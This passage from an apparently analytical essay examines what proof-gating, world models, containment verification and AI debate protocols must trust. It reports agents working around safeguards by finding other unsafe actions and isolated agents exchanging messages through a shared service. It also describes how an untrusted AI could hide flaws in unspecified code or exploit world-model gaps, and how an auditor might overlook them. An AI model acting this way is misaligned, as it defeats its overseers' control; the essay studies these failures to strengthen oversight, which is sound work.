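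In a test described on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel against six parts of the program. It also wrote 48 attack files based on known types of flaw in zlib.

Both bugs were in code that the proofs did not cover. The agents had proved no theorems about the archive reader, and a malformed archive could crash the program, although the ordinary unzip program handles such files. The fault here was the missing specification, because the agents would have had to fix the archive reader before they could prove a suitable theorem about it.

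The runtime bug was a memory error that affected every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. A better specification for lean-zip would not have exposed this bug, because proofs about a Lean program assume that the runtime works.

The verified code has no memory errors, which is impressive for software of this kind, but the theorems may not fully explain this, since Lean's design prevents many such errors. Claude, which had no information about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean.

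The location of the first bug is worrying for the archive program, because the untrusted model might hide its flaw in the code that handles names stored in an archive. In lean-zip, the archive reader was the part that nobody had specified.

### Whether people can write safety down

Some critics of proof-gating argue that the properties people care about most have no formal statement. To express the rule that an AI must not help terrorists spread harmful viruses, a specification would have to define "virus", "terrorist" and "help" in terms of the AI's inputs and outputs, and the definitions would have to stay correct in unusual cases. Even much simpler concepts are too hard to define this way. A colour image with 1,024 × 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a formula for which combinations show a dog.

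The best available substitute would be a neural network trained to recognise dogs. A proof could then refer to the network's output, but the network would become part of the trusted computing base. Nobody can review a neural network the way they can review a page of definitions, so the gate would again depend on an AI model's judgement.

Supporters reply that many useful properties are narrow and apply to almost every program. For example, a program should never access memory outside its own area or run forever. People can write such specifications once, review them thoroughly and reuse them. Supporters also argue that such coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, even if finer rules remain informal.

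The reply is convincing for properties of the program itself. It is weaker for other properties that supporters mention, such as keeping private information private or stopping robots from hurting people. Someone has to decide which information is private, and proving that a robot's movement won't hurt anyone requires a description of the world around it.

Enforcing a set of narrow rules also doesn't necessarily enforce a broad one. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of AI agents that carried out transactions with software tools. The safeguards stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. This was a single study, and its safeguards blocked actions as they happened instead of requiring proofs. But a gate that checks one narrow property at a time could have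 the same weakness.

Proof-gating can therefore support a claim about where a program writes files, like the one for the archive program, but it can't currently support the claim that an AI's work will do no harm. The critics are right that many people want this broader claim, but that doesn't make proving narrower ones pointless.

### What the remedies add to the trusted base

The usual remedy is human review, which adds the reviewers to the trusted computing base, along with whatever description of the requirements they compare the specification with. The *Annals* dataset shows that even experts with plenty of time miss problems. Reviewers also disagree with each other. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on only 76% to 91% of the cases.

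In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures, each of which a model had to prove or disprove in Lean. They took 50 of the formal statements from Formal Conjectures and generated 18 with AI. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about these problems, reviewed the AI-generated ones. Comparator ensured that a model proved exactly the approved statement. The paper lists the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as what must still be trusted. That is a good list for checking whether a proof is valid, but it leaves out the formal statements. The claim that a model has solved a famous problem also depends on those statements, and therefore on Bloom's review and the contributors to Formal Conjectures.

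This matters more when a gate accepts disproofs. A missing assumption usually makes a statement impossible to prove, but can also make it easy to disprove. GPT-6 Astra settled five of the conjectures across all its attempts, two of them by disproof. Bloom has since written informal explanations of all five solutions, which provide a further check because someone who follows the argument is likely to notice if it relies on a mistake in the statement. This check would not work for a gate meant to spare people from reading what the AI produces.

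Counterexample tests add less to the trusted base. Before using a specification, its authors can write several deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns an empty list, and confirm that each violates it. They should also check that a good program satisfies it and that at least one realistic input meets all its assumptions, since otherwise the specification could be vacuous. If a test exposes a fault, anyone can examine the counterexample without trusting whoever found it. But if the authors approve the specification because they found no counterexamples, they are trusting that the tests covered the right cases. For example, tests that check only a program's output won't reveal that it also deletes a file.

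A surprisingly easy proof is another warning that the specification may be wrong. Browning and colleagues invited their AI auditors to look for a simpler proof or disproof of a theorem, since finding one would suggest a misformalisation. For the archive program, a reviewer should be suspicious of a proof that never uses the code that turns names into locations.

AI audit seems to be the most promising addition, since it found 11 mistakes that careful people had missed. How much it adds to the trusted base depends on how people use it. Browning and colleagues had already reviewed every statement themselves, and they checked each of the AI's findings, so a false report would only have wasted their time, and a missed mistake would have left them with the statements they already had. If the audit replaces human review, people accept statements because the AI found nothing wrong with them, and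 the auditing model becomes part of the trusted base. It then needs the same scrutiny as the trusted model in AI control, including evidence that it would not deliberately overlook a gap that benefits the untrusted AI.

The order of the checks matters too, because people may read the specification less carefully if they know that an AI will check it after them. They can avoid this by recording their own verdict before they see the AI's, which also lets them measure how often each misses what the other finds.

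A wrong specification takes longer to repair than a faulty kernel. Rechecking the stored proofs may not help, because they show that the programs meet the old specification. The AI has to prove every affected program again, this time against the corrected specification, and until it succeeds, nobody knows which programs already in use meet it.

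## What proof-gating trusts: the world model

Even with a sound kernel and a correct specification, the archive program can write outside its folder on a real computer. The proof relies on a world model, here a description of how computers turn file names into locations, and assumption A₃ was that this description is right. Suppose the description treats only the forward slash as a separator between folders. Windows also accepts the backslash, so there a stored name that begins with "..\\" can lead out of the chosen folder. Under the world model, the same name refers to an oddly named file inside the folder, so the kernel accepts the proof even though the program is unsafe on Windows.

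An engineer can look up the rules for file names. But many supporters of proof-gating also want proofs about cars, power grids and synthetic DNA, and nobody has a complete set of rules for those.

### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the framework behind most of these proposals. Besides the world model, the framework has a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier, which provides evidence that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model.

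A world model is necessary because a proof without one can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs. That is enough for the sorting program, where only the output list matters, but not for a car, because whether a braking command prevents a crash depends on the road.

In the formal version, a policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification assigns each policy and model a number φ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range, for example

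φ(π, *m*) ≥ 0.999999.

The real world does not appear in this formula, so the result carries over to it only if the model allows for what really happens. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition says that the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible effects. But the verifier takes the model as given and can't check whether it meets this requirement, so the trust manifest has to list that as an assumption.

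The guarantee can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the right value as the verifier gets more computing time. All of these are relative to the world model.

### Ways to build a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank six options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column adds what people would still have to trust about the world:

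| Level | World model | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Whatever the AI has learned about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Its predictions, including those for new situations |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, which people test against models from the scientific literature | The learning method and the choice of tests |
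| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | The experts and the science they use |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Those laws, within the range where they are accurate |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Nothing about the outside world |

Level 5 is the safest, but very few useful claims about a car hold in every possible world. Level 4 would require enormous amounts of computation, and the laws of physics don't reveal whether there is ice on a particular road. Level 3 is probably the most realistic aim for engineered systems. (Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, but a handwritten model without a proof that connects it to physics seems to fit Level 3 better.)

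A system can combine levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. AI can also help write the models, preferably as programs that experts can read. This saves work, but an untrusted AI that drafts the world model could leave out an effect it later exploits.

### Uncertainty about the model

A world model can allow for ignorance in two ways. It can assign probabilities, such as a 1% chance that a pedestrian steps into the road. Or it can list possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is, and require the proof to hold for all of them. Computer scientists call this second approach nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people, because no model of human behaviour is both accurate and easy to understand. For example, the model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Allowing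 a wider range of behaviours is safer, but makes it harder to find a policy that meets the proof's requirements. A car that must allow for a pedestrian jumping out at any moment may be unable to drive past a crowded pavement.

The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, then the probability that it stays safe in the real world is at least

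(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This bound weakens quickly. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound for that hour is below 3%. The proof then provides little assurance, although a crash may still be unlikely. To guarantee 99% for the hour, ε would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million.

It is also unclear how to measure ε. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic may be far too low for an AI that searches for actions that look good in the model, since some of them look good only because the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again, which makes *n* smaller. This helps if new observations can expose a mistake in the model before the next period starts. Otherwise, the risk builds up over many short periods instead of one long one.

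### A valid proof and a crash

Suppose a proof shows that a self-driving car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can stop before it hits an obstacle 40 m ahead. The world model contains a friction coefficient μ of 0.7 between the tyres and the road. Full braking slows the car at a rate of μ*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s², so it stops after

*v*² / (2μ*g*) = 20² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 29 m.

The proof is valid, and the car stops with 11 m to spare. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, however, the same formula gives a stopping distance of about 68 m, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 13 m/s. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7.

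One remedy is to replace the single value with a range. If the model allows any friction from 0.3 upwards, the proof must cover the worst case, and the highest speed at which the car can stop within 40 m is

√(2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 40) ≈ 15.3 m/s.

The car now has to drive at about 55 km/h even on dry roads, and the proof still assumes that friction never falls below 0.3. If friction falls to 0.1, a car at that speed needs 120 m to stop.

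Another remedy, which Dalrymple and colleagues propose for self-driving cars, is to monitor whether the model's assumptions hold while the car is driving and switch to a backup system if they don't. The backup is necessary because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup has a more modest specification than the main controller and makes weaker assumptions about the road.

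| World model | Permitted speed | What the proof trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Friction is 0.7 | 20 m/s | Friction is at least 0.7 everywhere |
| Friction is 0.3 or more | 15.3 m/s | Friction is at least 0.3 everywhere |
| Friction is 0.3 or more, and a monitor measures it | 20 m/s if the reading is at least 0.7, otherwise 15.3 m/s | The sensor, the monitor's reaction time, the backup system, and a friction of at least 0.3 |

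The monitor lets the car drive faster on good roads but adds several parts to the trusted computing base. A sensor in the wheels measures the road under the car, while the proof is about the road ahead. If the surface becomes slippery 10 m after the car starts braking from 20 m/s, the car needs about 55 m in total to stop, even though the last reading was correct.

Small errors can also add up. If the sensor reads 0.7 when friction is really 0.6, the car stops after 34 m. If the sensor is right but the brakes respond half a second late, it stops after about 39 m. Either way, it stops short of the obstacle. If both happen, it needs 44 m and crashes. A reviewer who tests each part separately could pass both, so the proof has to account for both errors occurring together.

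### Shrinking the world to a software boundary

Friction matters because the car acts on a physical road. For the many AI agents that act only through software, a much smaller world model may be enough. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to agent frameworks, the programs that turn a language model's output into actions such as opening a file or calling a tool. Its proof makes no assumptions about the AI, representing it as a procedure with unspecified contents that may return any action the framework recognises, in any order. The proof covers what the framework does with those actions.

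Their theorem connects two descriptions of the framework, an abstract one that defines safe behaviour and a detailed one of how the framework operates. It has two conditions:

1. In the abstract description, every step obeys the safety policy, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. Every step in the detailed description matches a step in the abstract one with the same action, and if the abstract step obeys its policy, so does the detailed step.

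If both conditions hold, every step in the detailed description obeys the policy for every possible AI. The two descriptions start in matching states, and each step leads to another pair of matching states. An unsafe detailed step would therefore have to match an unsafe abstract step, which the first condition rules out.

A corollary extends this to the running system, but only if every effect the system has on the outside world appears as an event in the detailed description. Moon and Varshney's closely related requirement, "effect exclusivity", is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface.

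The method was tested on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specification, the descriptions and the proofs. In four runs on two example agents, the verifier Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. When testers fed the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

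These results show that AI can produce such proofs for a small framework, but not how hard it would be for a capable AI to get around the boundary. The runs also exposed a gap in the method's checks. When the safety policy template had no suitable field for what an agent did, the model that could see the agent's code sometimes left a field empty. The safety condition was then vacuously true, and all the checks passed.

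The stated trusted base consists of:

- the safety policy;
- the definitions that match the two descriptions;
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into recognised actions;
- Dafny and its compiler;
- effect exclusivity.

The last item is the most fragile because it is a claim that no other route exists. It fails if the agent can reach the network directly, go through a shared service as the OpenAI agents did in July 2026, or exploit a bug in the operating system or the runtime, where the lean-zip test found its memory error. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and they therefore recommend adding a sandbox beneath the verified layer.

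They also argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. That holds for the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions, but the system's overall safety does weaken, because a more capable AI is more likely to find a route that the model leaves out.

The policy also has to be narrow. If one of the approved tools can run any command, the proof provides almost no protection. An approved action can still do harm through its content, such as an email that deceives its reader. For the archive program, containment verification could help show that the untrusted model can't alter the real program itself, which was assumption B₄ under AI control. It can't show that the code the model submits is safe.

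### Whether anyone can model biology or people

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that useful world models exist outside software and simple machines. They point out that proofs are about symbols. NASA engineers formally checked part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The checks could rule out certain design errors in the computer, but they did not cover the parachute or the Martian atmosphere.

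Biology is the critics' favourite example, because some supporters have proposed DNA synthesis machines that work only if they have a proof of safety. The critics argue that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need data on the body's initial state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, adds that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. The talk's main objection is that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and that it might be better to study the threats directly.

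Supporters reply that a model can be correct without being precise. A model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees is useful if that range is safe, even if it can't predict the exact temperature. For viruses, they suggest checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, and this can be shown without simulating a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that would be an error on the side of caution.

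This answers the demand for precision well, but it doesn't deal with harm by routes other than infection. DNA could be dangerous because it codes for a toxin, or because someone inserts it into cells directly, and a model of how viruses enter cells covers neither. The assumption that infection is the only danger resembles effect exclusivity, but it is much harder to defend in biology because no engineer designed the boundary.

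Some supporters propose a simpler rule that lets the machine make only sequences on a list that a safety board has approved. The proof then needs only a model of the machine, not of biology. That seems much more feasible, but the board's judgement becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could carry out elaborate dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But that model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them.

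Critics ask how anyone could write down limits on human psychology that would stop an AI from manipulating its users. Some supporters concede that the framework is a poor fit for chatbots and for anything that depends on what particular individuals do, but they consider it promising for power grids and supply chains, where people understand the processes well.

Even when a program interacts only with other programs, modeling everything that matters can be infeasible. The program may send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Ruling this out would require a world model that includes that database and every other system the program could contact.

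The safety proof depends on the world model being accurate, so it should be paired with a monitor that tests the model while the system runs. Some critics also object that monitoring would be pointless if safety were really guaranteed, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but not a reason to omit the monitor.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the supporters' view in practice. It originally planned to use advanced AI to help experts model complex real-world processes, and to combine these models with proofs in a "gatekeeper" that would reduce the risks from other AI agents.

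The agency later moved £18 million from machine learning to modelling and verification tools, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026. The plan's first application is cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, though existing projects will run to completion. A team on one of those projects has interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't show how well a guarantee based on those models would hold up in a real supply chain.

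ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing rapidly, not because of a failure to model the physical world. So the decision isn't evidence that the critics are right, but it postpones some of the work that could have shown they were wrong.

Ammann also writes that in fields such as epidemiology and climate science, the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Checking consistency would still be valuable, since it could expose contradictions between parts of a large model. But a consistent model can be false, like the model with a friction of 0.7, which contains no contradiction but causes the car that relies on it to crash on a slippery road.

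### The five questions applied to the world model

The untrusted AI can exploit the world model without writing it, by choosing actions or code that are safe in the model but not in reality, such as a routine for the archive program that fails only on backslashes. A powerful AI may also change its surroundings, and Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that using it will create situations nobody has seen before.

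The kernel gives the same verdict whether the world model is right or wrong. The first visible sign of an error may be an accident, unless a monitor detects that observations differ from the model's predictions. A monitor can do this only for quantities it measures, so a car that measures only friction won't detect that its load has shifted.

Testers can check parts of a model against known answers, for instance by braking on wet, dry and icy roads. Such tests can show that a value is wrong, but they rarely reveal a missing effect, because testers tend to vary things already in the model.

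A second team could build its own model, and the gate could require a proof under both. This would catch many slips, such as the forgotten backslash. It would help less where both teams rely on the same textbooks and incomplete science. A monitor is a more independent check because it takes its data from the world, but it may raise the alarm too late to prevent harm.

Repairing the world model can start with a small edit, such as changing 0.7 to 0.3. The old proof then no longer applies, and every car that depends on it has to slow down or stop until the AI finds a new proof. If the model is missing an effect, somebody has to discover that first, which in the physical world may happen only after a crash.

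## What debate trusts: the rules and the debaters

Proof-gating needs a mathematical statement of what is safe and, often, of how the world works, but debate doesn't, because the judge can settle a dispute in ordinary language. For the archive program, two AIs argued over whether a change was safe, and the judge examined only the step they disagreed about. But even a judge who is always right about that step can reach a wrong verdict if the rules let a false argument win, or if the debaters don't try to win.

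### How one step can settle a large question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Counting prime numbers is one of their examples. Suppose one AI, the proposer, claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. The proposer has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first figure is right, so the other AI, the challenger, disputes the second. The proposer then claims 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and the challenger disputes the 5. They keep splitting the disputed range until it contains a single number, such as 91, which the proposer has to claim is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13, so the challenger wins.

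If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too, so a false claim always contains an error the challenger can attack, while a true claim contains none. The judge only has to add the parts and test one number at the end. Halving a range of 100 numbers until one is left takes seven steps, and a range of a trillion takes only 40.

Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A judge limited to quick checks can directly verify answers that come with a short proof, a class of problems known as NP. By judging a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The claim *q* is true if

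∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, the proposer has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever the challenger replies, the proposer has a good answer, and so on until the judge *H* decides in the proposer's favour.

The theorem assumes a judge who applies *H* correctly and debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. In the prime example, the challenger has to know the exact count for every range. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

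A small change in the rules can greatly affect how often the honest debater wins. In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", an honest and a dishonest player took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, an image classifier. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the dishonest player.

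Irving and colleagues mainly intended debate as a training method. The AIs debate during training, the winner receives a reward, and afterwards people can use the answers without a debate. A gate would instead require a debate about every output. Anyone who relies on training alone also has to trust that the AI behaves in use as it did in training.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. Under its rules, the honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even if the opponent's is unlimited, and the judge needs far less than either debater.

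The rules are simplest if everyone gives the same answer to a given question. The proposer writes out its whole argument, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks that step.

People often disagree, however, so the main version of the protocol treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers the same question "yes" with some probability. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. The task is a list of instructions with *T* steps, some of which consult the oracle. The proposer claims that following them gives the answer "yes" with probability at least 2/3. Each round then covers one step:

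1. The proposer states the probability that the step produces a 1 rather than a 0, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is.
3. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the step counts as 1, otherwise as 0.
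4. The challenger either lets the debate continue or stops it.
5. If the challenger stops it, the verifier, a simple program that runs the check for the judge, puts the disputed question to the oracle many times. The challenger wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from the stated probability. Otherwise the proposer wins.

If the challenger never stops the debate, the last step is the verdict.

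For example, an AI acting as the proposer might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would agree that the study is flawed. If the challenger objects, raters say whether they agree, and the proposer wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

The theorem also requires the task to be *K*-Lipschitz, which limits how strongly the conclusion depends on the oracle. If the oracle's probability of answering "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the final answer is "yes" must change by less than *K*δ. With *K* = 1, changing the oracle's probabilities by up to one percentage point changes the final probability by less than one point.

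Many ordinary tasks fail this test. Suppose a task ends in "yes" only if 100 independent judgements all come out "yes". If the probability of "yes" for each judgement falls from 100% to 99%, the probability of a final "yes" falls from 100% to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, so *K* must be at least 63. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

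### Twenty million judgements about one step

The protocol sets *d* = ⌈150*K*⌉, which is 150*K* rounded up to a whole number, and has the verifier draw

*r* = 192 *d*² ln 100

samples from the oracle. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150, and

*r* = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

(The original has "log", but the proof works only with the natural logarithm.) The count is so high because the challenger wins if the proposer's figure is off by 1/(4*d*), or 1/600, and measuring an opinion that precisely takes a very large poll. At one minute per judgement, settling a single step would take about 166 years of full-time work.

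Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Getting the risk of accepting a false claim below 1% would take a majority vote over roughly 130 debates.

A sharper standard inequality improves the constants and reduces the number of judgements to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean with somewhat different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. The theorem shows that the number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But this result is theoretical, and a developer who asked 20 raters instead of 20 million could not claim its guarantee.

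A developer could replace the raters with a model trained to imitate them, but that model would then join the trusted computing base. The software that keeps the copies of each debater apart would also be part of that base. Such isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages.

In deployment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would leave people out and accept the proposer's output unless the challenger objects. The challenger is then trusted in the security sense, because nothing else would catch a flaw it lets through.

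The theorem also doesn't establish that the raters are right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of this kind treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If most people misread a line of code in the same way, a debate that follows every rule will confirm their mistake.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

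Suppose an AI defends a change to the archive program with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The challenger has good reason to believe that the conclusion is false, but can't find the wrong step, and neither can the AI that wrote the argument. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 in 1,000. To catch it with 99% probability, the judge would need about 4,600 random checks, far more than the 1,000 needed to check every step once.

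Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that *x* is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers below *x* into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but the challenger can't tell which one to dispute.

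The judge can't solve the problem by siding with the challenger whenever it has doubts. To the judge, a correct argument with 1,000 steps looks the same as one with a hidden mistake, because the challenger can't find a mistake in either. Accepting both kinds of argument means accepting some false claims, and rejecting both makes debate useless for long arguments.

The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by requiring the proposer to write out an argument that people could check step by step. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works, so debate would save much less effort than intended.

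### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the challenger's task. One AI, the *prover*, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction right, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error.

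In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can predict that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. It then gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and the whole argument a 0% chance. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so whichever step it picks is probably correct, and the estimate for that step was off by only 0.1 percentage points. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

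The estimator could use the same tactic against an argument whose 1,000 steps are all correct. It would then be denying a true conclusion, but each estimate would again be off by only 0.1 points. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it needs a new condition, *ρ-stability*. This requires that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

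An argument that needs all 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, because changing any one step overturns it. An argument that rests on many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. An error would have to affect a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

An honest prover wins only if it can find a stable way to break down its claim and can correctly answer the subclaims. Otherwise the estimator wins, and the result is a false rejection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This suits a gate, where a false rejection is safer than a false acceptance. But many arguments about code are chains in which every step matters, and the protocol may reject them even when they are correct. One suggestion is to require a Lean proof for the mathematical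 subclaims and debate only the rest. A reviewer would then have to trust everything on both the debate and proof-gating lists.

The safety guarantee holds only on average over a range of questions, so the prover could still regularly win with false answers to a few particular ones. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's, and in the proof, the computation it needs grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, that factor exceeds a billion.

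Debate also depends on the proof being correct. The July 2026 version reports that an earlier version had an error in the main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

### How the conditions changed in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, the proposer loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with calculated probabilities.

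Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that requires a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so checking one of them at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single error would overturn the majority. The challenger can object to this narrow margin, and the proposer then loses even if it was telling the truth.

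If the debate has *L* levels, the chance of reaching an error is at least 1/ρ*ᴸ*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would have a 99% chance of catching a false claim. With 99 subclaims at each level, an exhaustive search would have to check 970,299 branches.

This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Both properties are clear improvements for a gate, because an untrusted AI may behave well on nearly every output and cheat on one.

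| Protocol | What the honest side needs | What the argument must be like | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | Any problem in PSPACE | Every question, with perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Moderate computing power and accurate predictions of human judgement | People could check every step, and *K* is small | Every question |
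| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Answers to all subclaims for the prover, and more computing power than the prover for the estimator | Stable, or the protocol rejects it | The average over many questions |
| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Answers to all subclaims for the proposer, and enough repeated debates for the challenger | Stable, or the protocol rejects it | Every question |

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ*ᴸ*. Checking an argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps therefore still takes about as much work as reading it. Further progress requires an assumption about how human judgements relate to one another, and that assumption would need its own entry in the trust manifest.

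All these results concern debaters that already know how to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) objected in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that debate is supposed to be a way of training AI, but most of the theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. They studied debaters that must learn this from the verdicts. In some cases they constructed, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes.

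They also found cases in which a few wrong verdicts cause many wrong answers. For any constant *m* above 1, there is a problem that the best learner masters with *m* mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *m* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. These are worst cases and may not be typical, but they mean a developer can't assume that a judge who errs 1% of the time will produce an AI that errs about 1% of the time.

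### What a safety case has to assume about the debaters

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on an AI trained this way. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours, and then the developers reset the data centre. The safety case makes four main claims:

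1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do better with a different strategy.
2. At that point, the AI gives wrong answers to at most a small share of questions.
3. This share stays small in use.
4. Errors at this rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on the judge and on rules that defeat obfuscated arguments. The other three are about the debaters and the setting.

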